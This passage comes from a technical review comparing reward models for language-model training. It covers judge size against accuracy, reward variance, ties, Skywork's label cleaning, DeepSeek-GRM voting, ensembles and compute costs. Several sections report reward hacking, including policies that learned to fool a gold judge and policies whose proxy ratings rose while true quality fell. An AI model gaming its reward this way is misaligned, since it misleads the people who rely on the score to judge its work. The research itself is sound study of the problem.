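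The best evidence comes from Ivison and colleagues, who repeated their training with weaker KL penalties, allowing the policy to move further. The average score fell sharply with the 13B reward model but held up with the 70B one, which gave its best results at a lower penalty. A strong penalty can therefore make a small and a large reward model look alike, because the small model's errors become apparent when the penalty is weak. This result is predictable from Gao and colleagues' curves, in which reward models of different sizes differed mainly in how soon over-optimisation set in.

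The number of updates does not explain the difference. Hou and colleagues had more than 200,000 training prompts and used 128 per update, so one pass through the data takes over 1,500 updates. Nvidia's final 8B run took about 800. But Hou and colleagues used a KL penalty and clipped rewards, which limited how much a flawed score could change the policy, and Nvidia's comparison used neither.

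## When the more accurate reward model trains the worse policy

In Nvidia's comparison, the larger reward models were also more accurate on RewardBench, so the results cannot show whether size or accuracy helped the policy. Raychev and colleagues compared reward models of equal size but different accuracy, and the less accurate one usually trained the better policy. Their experiment covers creative writing, where no program can check an answer.

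### The creative-writing experiment

The reward models were all generative reward models, or judges, that read two stories and name the better one. Every model came from the Qwen3 family. The experiment had four steps:

1. The team trained a 32B gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
2. The gold judge labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and the team trained smaller judges, with 0.6B to 14B parameters, on these labels.
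3. Each smaller judge supplied the training signal for a policy with 0.6B to 8B parameters.
4. Every 10 training steps, the policy wrote a set of test stories. The gold judge compared stories from different runs and stages, and the team turned the results into Elo ratings.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

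The smaller judges came in two versions. A direct-answer judge outputs only its verdict and learned by imitating the gold judge's labels. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first and learned through GRPO, which rewarded each correct verdict.

The policies learned by online direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy writes two stories for the same prompt, and the judge compares them twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the team discards the pair. Otherwise the policy trains on it with this loss:

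loss = −log sigmoid(β × (c − r))

Here c is the logarithm of the factor by which the chosen story's probability has changed since the start of training, and r is the same quantity for the rejected story. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss from reward model training, with the change in each story's probability replacing its score. If the chosen story has become ten times as likely and the rejected story half as likely, c − r is about 3.0. With the team's β of 0.02, the sigmoid is only 0.515, so training keeps increasing c − r.

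Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy. As training continues, the judge therefore has to compare stories that are less and less like the human-written ones it was trained on.

### Higher accuracy, lower-rated policies

The reasoning judges matched the gold judge's labels more often than the direct-answer judges at every size. At 4B, training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But policies trained with the direct-answer judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

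| Policy | Judge | Direct-answer lead at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven wins out of eight. The intervals reflect only chance in the gold judge's comparisons. They don't include variation between training runs, which could be large. Each setting had only one run per type of judge.

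Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use separate scales, so only their directions can be compared. Gao and colleagues measured the same over-optimisation with scalar reward models.

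A more accurate version of the same judge can also train a worse policy. A 4B reasoning judge was 59.7% accurate before training, 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. This comparison has fewer confounders because both versions have the same size, format and training method, but it involves only one judge.

Static accuracy can mislead in this way because it is measured on human-written stories, while in training the judge compares stories written by the policy. It also counts every mistake equally. In DPO, a wrong verdict reverses the direction of the update, and some pairs change the policy much more than others, so two judges with the same error rate can train very different policies if one makes its mistakes on more influential pairs. The judges also differ in how often they contradict themselves, which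 changes the set of pairs left for training.

Another possible reason is that GRPO rewarded the reasoning judges only for their final verdicts, so they may have learned a style of reasoning that gives the right verdict on human stories but fails on unfamiliar ones. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure how much any of these effects contributed.

### Gains from larger judges

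A judge's size predicted the trained policy's rating better than the judge's accuracy did. With a 4B policy, the average rating of the five best snapshots rose from 1,467 with a 4B direct-answer judge to 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge, the largest the team tried. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less consistently. The 8B reasoning judge trained a policy rated 1,488, while the 14B one trained a policy rated only 1,437.

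The 4B policy trained with the 14B direct-answer judge scored 1,630, nearly matching an 8B policy trained with a 4B judge (1,645). The judge runs only during training, while the policy runs every time someone uses it, so a developer could save money overall by using a large judge if it makes a smaller policy good enough.

Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 runs. With direct-answer judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116. The formula has six coefficients for 16 runs, so it summarises these runs but is a weak basis for predictions.

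The best split of parameters between policy and judge also depended on the judge's format. An 8B policy with a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy with an 8B judge when the judges answered directly, but with reasoning judges the 4B policy and 8B judge did better, by 1,488 to 1,402.

### How much the gold judge can prove

The experiment cannot show that reasoning itself caused the worse results, because the direct-answer judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. The team did train a 4B judge to imitate a larger model's reasoning, but its accuracy reached only 64.7%, and they did not use this method for the main comparison.

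The gold judge may also have favoured policies trained with the direct-answer judges, since it was itself a direct-answer model and, like them, learned by imitation. If they share its biases, policies trained with them will write stories that it overrates. The gold judge agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time on human-written stories, but nobody checked its verdicts on the policies' stories against human readers.

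A follow-up test gives reason for doubt. The team took the best snapshots from two settings, one with 4B judges and one with 14B judges, and had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 40 pairs of stories from each. It chose the direct-answer side in 17 of 40 comparisons (42.5%) with 4B judges and 25 of 40 (62.5%) with 14B judges, while the gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82%. Overall, it chose the direct-answer side in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. Qwen3-235B therefore found much less of an advantage than the gold judge had, if any. It was also a direct-answer model from the Qwen3 family, so it is not a fully independent check.

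High ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the direct-answer run's best snapshot began with the same line, and the stories repeated lines more often than those from the reasoning run. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise a policy for starting every story the same way.

These limits weaken the claim that direct-answer judges produce better writing. They matter less for the finding about accuracy, because the team measured static accuracy and policy quality against the same gold judge. The judges that agreed with the gold judge more often usually trained policies that it rated lower.

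### The opposite result with a reasoning gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and found that reasoning judges did better. The team, from Meta and Yale, used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on those scores, then used the judges to train three policies of 4B to 8B parameters with GRPO.

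The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct answer | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, direct answer, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
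| 4B, reasoning, imitation of the gold judge's reasoning first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation of the gold judge's reasoning first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement again did not predict the outcome. Two of the reasoning judges had almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, but opposite results. The 14B direct-answer judge with written criteria had the highest agreement and still led to reward hacking. Larger direct-answer judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it.

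The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained this way also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the gold judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained with the judges most similar to it in format and training. When Liu and colleagues read the answers whose scores had risen, they found that the policies had learned to fool the gold judge instead of answering better, so their result is not evidence that reasoning judges train more useful policies.

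### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model is perfectly accurate if it puts all answers in the right order, even if the best and worst scores differ by only a hundredth of a point. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps, so very small gaps can make it very slow.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this effect using reward variance. For one prompt, this is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, with each answer weighted by how often the current policy gives it. The Princeton team proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

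(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for the true quality of the answers as well as for the reward model's scores. When the variance is low, the gradient that drives learning is close to zero, and the proof establishes that it cannot grow back quickly.

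A less accurate reward model can train a policy faster. Suppose, for example, a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time.

| Answer | True quality | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

The flat reward model ranks all three pairs correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.0003. The spread-out reward model ranks the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 67%, but its variance is 0.19.

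In a simple policy, each answer has a logit, a number that sets its probability. One step of policy gradient training changes each logit by

learning rate × probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

With a learning rate of 1, one training step with the flat reward model raises the good answer's logit by 0.007 and its probability from 33.3% to 33.6%. The average true quality rises from 0.500 to 0.502. The spread-out reward model is less accurate, but it raises the same logit by 0.2 and the probability to 40.3%. The average true quality rises to 0.547, about twenty times the improvement from the flat model.

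Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve a policy than one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good answer that the policy sometimes produces.

Multiplying the flat reward model's scores by 25 solves the problem in the example, because the calculation uses exact probabilities. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so multiplying the scores also enlarges the sampling noise. In Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the pattern.

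GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, which rescales them automatically. In the three-answer example, the policy would then learn faster from the flat reward model than from the other one, but in real training the division also enlarges small errors, such as a slight preference for longer answers. The theory therefore applies most directly to methods that do not use this division.

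### What the experiments on variance found

Razin and colleagues used such a method, RLOO, in their main experiment. RLOO compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. They trained a 2.8B policy against seven rewards on a common scale. One was a strong reward model that stood in for true quality, and another was a copy of it with the same ranking but smaller gaps between scores. The other five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models.

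After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures exclude the true reward and cover only six reward models, one of which the team deliberately gave low reward variance, so they are better as an illustration of the theory than as an estimate of how often the problem occurs.

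Early in training, one of the five reward models improved true quality faster than training on the true reward itself, but this advantage was temporary. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given quality with a smaller KL divergence. A developer therefore needs a reward model with enough variance for the policy to learn at a useful speed and enough accuracy for it to keep improving.

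Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for this method, even if its scores barely differ. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling much better than those of PPO.

### Why different policies need different reward models

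Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because each answer's score is weighted by how likely the policy is to give that answer. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, X and Y. One reward model gives X a score of 1 and everything else 0, and another does the same for Y. If a policy writes X 30% of the time and Y 0.1% of the time, the reward variance is 0.21 under the first model and about 0.001 under the second. The policy learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that writes Y 30% of the time and X 0.1% of the time.

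Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. With both RLOO and GRPO, the reward model that produced the largest gain in true quality differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on its own score, but its low accuracy kept their true quality from rising as much.

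A single ranking of reward models therefore cannot be right for every developer. The same reasoning suggests that a reward model may stop being useful as policies improve. If an old reward model gives all of a new policy's answers similar scores, learning slows, even if the reward model ranks the answers correctly. A larger reward model might separate such answers better, but this does not follow from the theory, and the experiments used reward models of at most 8B parameters and did not isolate the effect of size.

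### Mistakes that speed up training

Some ranking mistakes do no harm, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, studies a policy that can give one excellent answer with a reward of 1, one mediocre answer with a reward of 0.8, and many bad answers with a reward of −1. If the policy gives the excellent answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. By the update rule above, the mediocre answer's logit then rises about 17 times as fast as the excellent one's, because the policy gives the mediocre answer far more often. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time.

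If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, training raises only the excellent answer's logit. The mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy but speeds up learning. Mistakes on answers that the policy almost never gives have little effect on learning.

Shang and colleagues then trained each of four policies, with 1B to 3B parameters, against 13 reward models. They also devised a version of accuracy that ignores a mistake if the wrongly preferred answer still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Nvidia's team had also found, in *Nemotron-Cascade*, that RewardBench scores only weakly predicted the results of training.

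The same effect can make partial credit harmful. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7B policy on prompts that each came with two exact instructions, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other and the policy earned half the reward for each, it sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding the policy only when it followed both could teach it both. When the two instructions were about equally easy, either reward scheme tended to work.

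### Tied scores

When the reward model gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the scores have no variance. GRPO then assigns each answer an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in open-ended questions on medicine and science. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the answer met, divided by the total positive weight. The policy wrote eight answers per question, giving 28 pairs. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are ties, a tie rate of 53.6%.

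The researchers compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings allow many more possible rewards. With three equally weighted criteria, they can produce 31 different totals, compared with four for true-or-false marks.

Ratings produced a lower tie rate than true-or-false marks in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Policies trained on ratings also had the higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false marks, agreeing less well with the reference labels in all four settings.

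The evidence has some weaknesses. Many of the differences in test scores were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. One of the clearer gains was from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. Because a rating can be partly right, Zhang and colleagues had to measure accuracy differently for the two formats, so the accuracy figures are not strictly comparable. With a 7B policy and a 7B judge, ratings did better on three of four tests.

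Tie rates alone do not predict the outcome either. In one medical setting, having gpt-oss-20b give its marks without an explanation raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4%. All eight answers got the same reward in 38.8% of groups, up from 6.2%. The trained policy still scored about the same on both medical tests, apparently because the remaining groups contained enough information for it to learn as much as before.

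Better scores can also fail to help where they are most needed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward whose probabilities tracked the true accuracy of a 1.7B policy's answers about twice as closely as an ordinary judge's did. The reward remained reliable throughout training, with no sign of reward hacking. But only part of this improvement carried over to the policy, because in some groups of answers both the new reward and the judge gave almost no usable signal.

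Generative reward models can produce near-ties even when they rank answers well. Developers often use the probability such a model assigns to the verdict "A" as its score. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the verdict is usually settled, and the probability no longer reflects how much better one answer is. *RRC* describes a test of a scalar and a generative reward model built on the same 3B model and trained on the same comparisons. The generative one was much better at ranking answers, but most of this advantage disappeared when its probabilities served as rewards in reinforcement learning.

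The researchers instead compared the policy's answers with one another and used each answer's number of wins as its reward. With eight answers, the rewards range from 0 to 7. Replacing probability-based rewards with these ranking-based ones raised the policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on the second version of Arena Hard. Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, so a lighter version compares each answer with a few fixed reference answers. However, Raychev and colleagues' results cannot be explained by verdicts being poorly converted into scores, because they used online DPO, which learns from the verdicts directly.

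## Small reward models with better data or more sampling

Developers can improve a small reward model without making it larger by giving it written criteria or limiting it to a single field such as code. For general use, they can also correct the labels it learns from, or have it judge the same answers several times and combine the results. Label correction and repeated judging have each produced small reward models that beat much larger ones on fixed tests. There is less evidence from policy training, and repeated judging can take more computation than a single judgement from a much larger model.

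### Cleaning 40 million comparisons

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) trained scalar reward models with 0.6B to 8B parameters, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and focusing their effort on the data. They collected 40 million public comparisons from more than 40 sources, nearly all of them containing text written by language models, and kept 26 million.

The first stage of the selection covered fewer than a million comparisons and ran for eight rounds:

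1. Language models described each comparison: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial it was, what the user seemed to want, and how to choose between the answers.
2. Human annotators labelled some of the comparisons with the help of these notes, search engines and AI assistants, but made the final decision themselves. The team called these gold labels.
3. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models, called silver labels, and tested it on the gold ones.
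4. For each gold comparison that the reward model got wrong, the team looked up eight similar comparisons that nobody had checked yet. For those it got right, the number was 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability it gave to the correct choice. A p of 0.6 led to four new comparisons and a p of 0.9 to one.
5. Several language models voted on the new comparisons, with similar gold examples in their instructions. Their verdicts became silver labels for the next round.

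The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human help. The team trained another reward model on gold labels alone. A comparison stayed in the data if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the panel of language models. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of its reversals.

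Most of the improvement came from the human labels. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons brought no improvement over the small starting set. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Human labels helped more when annotators had the notes and the tools, adding 3.2 points compared with 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. After eight rounds, the filtered data gave a score of 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it.

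Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each, for a total of roughly 100,000 labels costing at most about $80,000.

### Size still matters on the same data

The table compares the Skywork models with INF-ORM, a 70B scalar model that had the highest average among earlier open reward models. The last column covers the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

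| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 | Wrong answer has better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 73.8 | 76.5 | 54.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 68.3 | 59.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 75.5 | 67.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 64.3 | 57.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 74.7 | 67.8 |
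| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 |

The 1.7B model has a higher average score than the 70B model, although the 70B model is ahead on both versions of RewardBench. In a preliminary run, an 8B model overtook INF-ORM after training on only 290,000 curated comparisons.

Better labels can therefore outweigh a fortyfold difference in size, but size still matters. Within each family, the average score rises with each increase in model size, although for the Qwen3 models the gains shrink from 4.3 to 2.6 to 1.5 points. Larger models improve most where style favours the wrong answer, as they did in the WorldPM experiments. Liu and colleagues noted that larger starting models bring greater gains, but did not train a 70B model on their data because of the cost. INF-ORM's score is therefore weak evidence of what a 70B model could reach with their labels.

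The starting model matters too. The reward model built on Llama 8B scores 6.5 points higher than the one built on Qwen3 8B, a larger gap than that between the 1.7B and 8B Qwen3 models. Nvidia's team had also found Qwen3 a weak starting point for a reward model.

The selection also favoured easy cases, because annotators prioritised objective questions with little controversy and discarded comparisons they could not decide. The team suspects that the benchmarks, too, consist largely of comparisons with a clear winner. High scores on them are weaker evidence of how well a model judges the close, subjective comparisons on which people often disagree.

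### From benchmark scores to policies

The Skywork team also used its reward models to train two policies. The table shows each policy's average score on four chat benchmarks scored by AI judges. The 27B reward model is from Skywork's previous generation.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Older 27B reward model | New 4B reward model | New 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
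| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 52.3 |

The new 4B reward model trained better policies than the older 27B one, so in this case better data made up for a sevenfold difference in size. The test did not include INF-ORM or any other 70B reward model.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) also got poor results with Skywork's Llama 8B model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a study of how to build preference data cheaply. Thirty language models answered each prompt, a selection method picked two of the answers, and a judge decided which was better. The team chose Qwen3-235B as the judge, which scored 74.4% on RewardBench 2, about ten points below the Skywork model. In early experiments they had used the Skywork model's scores as labels instead, and the policies trained on those labels were significantly worse.

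The decline is a reason for caution, but Melikidze and colleagues gave no figures for it and did not explain it. The scorer also labelled fixed pairs of answers, mainly for DPO, rather than scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Still, this is another case in which the scorer with the higher benchmark result led to the worse policy. The team did keep a 4B Skywork model in its system to help estimate the uncertainty in each answer's quality.

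Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a small reward model more narrowly. In *Rufus-Air*, they trained a mixture-of-experts policy with 106B total and 12B active parameters in eight stages, and used Skywork's Qwen3 8B reward model only in the last, for open-ended chat. Earlier stages taught skills such as mathematics, coding and tool use with other sources of reward. The team put the chat stage last because learned rewards are the easiest to exploit, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit them.

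The team left out instruction-following and agentic prompts because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met complex requirements. With the varied prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The final run used about 76,000 simpler prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and penalised long answers.

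The small reward model worked well on those prompts. The policy's win rate on the second version of Arena Hard rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The creative-writing win rate was still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's own trained version of the same base model.

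RewardBench 2 had already shown this weakness. The Qwen3 8B reward model scored 94.0% on safety and 96.4% on whether an answer stays on topic, but only 49.1% on precise instructions, where guessing gives 25%. Its average of 78.2% does not show this gap. A developer who wants to use a small reward model can check these category scores first and leave out the prompts the model is likely to misjudge.

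### Many judgements from one model

Running a scalar reward model again on the same answer adds nothing because the score doesn't change, but a generative reward model can write a different judgement each time. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B generative reward model based on Google's Gemma 2, and combined many of its judgements to improve accuracy.

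For each prompt, DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles, which are criteria suited to that prompt and its answers. It then critiques each answer using these principles and scores it from 1 to 10. Poor principles help little. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o judged hard chat questions with 76.1% accuracy without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the team kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts.

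DeepSeek-GRM therefore learned to write principles and critiques together. It first imitated judgements from a larger DeepSeek model. The team had removed the incorrect judgements, along with any comparison that the larger model got right in all three attempts. The team then trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

The team uses more computation by sampling several judgements, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and adding up the scores. Eight judgements give each answer a total between 8 and 80, which allows finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10. A second model, a meta reward model that is also 27B, can first estimate whether each judgement is correct, so that only the better-rated half count towards the total.

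Suppose that DeepSeek-GRM judges answers A and B four times:

| Judgement | Score for A | Score for B | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Second | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Third | 3 | 9 | No |
| Fourth | 6 | 7 | No |
| Total of all four | 24 | 28 | |
| Total after filtering | 15 | 12 | |

B wins without the filter, mainly because of the third judgement, but A wins when the filter is used. The filter helps only if the meta reward model can recognise a bad judgement.

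The next table compares DeepSeek-GRM with larger models. The last column averages RewardBench with three other test sets.

| Reward model | Judgements | RewardBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 1 | 86.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 8 | 87.7 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 32 | 88.5 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B with filter | 8 | 89.8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B with filter | 32 | 90.4 | 72.8 |
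| DeepSeek-GRM 671B | 1 | 88.4 | |
| Nemotron-4 340B (scalar) | 1 | 92.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 86.7 | 71.3 |

The 27B model matched the 671B version with 32 judgements, and beat it with only eight when the filter was used. DeepSeek concluded that extra judgements can help more than extra parameters. But the 671B version had less training, with only 50,000 sampled judgements and no reinforcement learning, while the 27B model had 186,000 followed by reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the 27B model scored 84.5%, 3.9 points below the 671B version. DeepSeek also did not test the 671B version with voting.

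Even with voting, the 27B judge trailed a scalar model of the same size on questions with checkable answers. The judge scored 59.8% with one judgement and 63.2% with 32 filtered ones, while the scalar model, trained on compatible data, scored 66.7%. The judge scored 91.6% when given the correct answer to compare with, so its main difficulty was working out the answer.

Better data seems to have helped more than voting. On the same four test sets, Skywork's 1.7B model averages 76.6, compared with 72.8 for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 filtered judgements. This comparison is rough because the two teams' test procedures differ. The teams report different scores, 60.2 and 69.5, for the same older reward model on the same benchmark.

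All of DeepSeek's results come from fixed tests. The team considered its judge too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. *RRC* offers some evidence from policy training, where policies improved when a generative reward model judged each pair several times and training used the majority verdict.

### Ensembles of small reward models

Before generative judges became common, researchers got several opinions by training several scalar models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with groups of five small reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. The team compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

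combined score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose one answer gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 from five reward models, and another gets 2.5 from all five. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.0 against 2.5. But its variance is 4, so subtracting λ times the variance, with λ at 0.5, lowers its score to 1.0 and the second answer wins. The second answer also wins if each answer is given its lowest score. With either method, a policy gains little from an answer that exploits a flaw in only one of the models.

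With 44M reward models and best-of-N sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30%, or 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In PPO, the two cautious ensemble methods still needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which limited the policy's improvement. Ensembling added to the gains from using larger reward models. But all five models started from the same pre-trained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues later found that the models in such ensembles share many flaws.

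### What a judgement costs

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to run a language model is

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

where the tokens include those the model reads and those it writes. An 8B scalar reward model that reads an answer of 2,000 tokens needs 2 × 8 billion × 2,000, or about 3.2 × 10^13 operations. A judge with 55B active parameters that reads two such answers and writes a verdict of 2,000 tokens processes 6,000 tokens and needs about 6.6 × 10^14, some 20 times as much. The judge's size accounts for a factor of about 7, and the second answer and the written verdict for a factor of 3.

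The number of comparisons also matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy with 55B active parameters writes 16 answers to a prompt. The judge can compare them in a ring, each with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons. Comparing every answer with every other takes 120. The method in *RRC* that compares each answer with a few fixed reference answers takes 64 comparisons with four references.

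The table compares these costs with the cost of generating the answers. In the last column, the policy also generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the reward model does not process this reasoning.

| Scoring method | Operations for 16 answers | Relative to generation, answers only | Relative to generation, with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar model | 5.1 × 10^14 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
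| 55B judge, ring | 1.1 × 10^16 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 55B judge, four references | 4.2 × 10^16 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 55B judge, all pairs | 7.9 × 10^16 | 22.5 | 2 |

The ring needs far fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs, but it gives less information. If each answer's reward is its number of wins, the ring can produce only 0, 1 or 2, so many of the 16 answers will tie, while comparing all pairs can produce anything from 0 to 15.

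By the same estimate, DeepSeek's voting saves memory but uses more arithmetic. The 671B model has only about 37B active parameters, while all of the 27B model's parameters are active. If the two models' judgements are equally long, the 32 votes the 27B model needs to match the 671B model take about 23 times as much arithmetic as one judgement from the larger model. Eight votes with the filter take about 12 times as much, because the meta reward model also has to process every judgement. Voting still makes sense for a developer who lacks the memory for a 671B model or already has the smaller one running.

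Running a small reward model can also take significant compute. Rufus-Air's reward model has about one thirteenth as many total parameters as its policy, but two thirds as many active parameters. When the policy writes only a short answer with no reasoning, scoring that answer takes two thirds as much arithmetic as writing it.

Operation counts also understate how long written verdicts take, since writing a token takes longer than reading one. Melikidze and colleagues found that their judge worked about 15 times faster when it gave only a number. It also agreed with the existing preference labels slightly more often, at 76.7% compared with 73.5% when it reasoned first. A developer can therefore make a large judge much faster without shrinking it, by leaving out the written reasoning where it does not improve the verdict.

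Long reasoning by the policy does the most to reduce the relative savings from a small reward model. When each answer takes 22,000 tokens to produce, a ring of comparisons by the 55B judge adds only about a quarter to the compute used for generation. The 8B scalar model still uses a twentieth of the judge's compute, but replacing the judge with it would cut the combined compute for generation and scoring by only about a fifth.

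## Rubric graders for medicine and science

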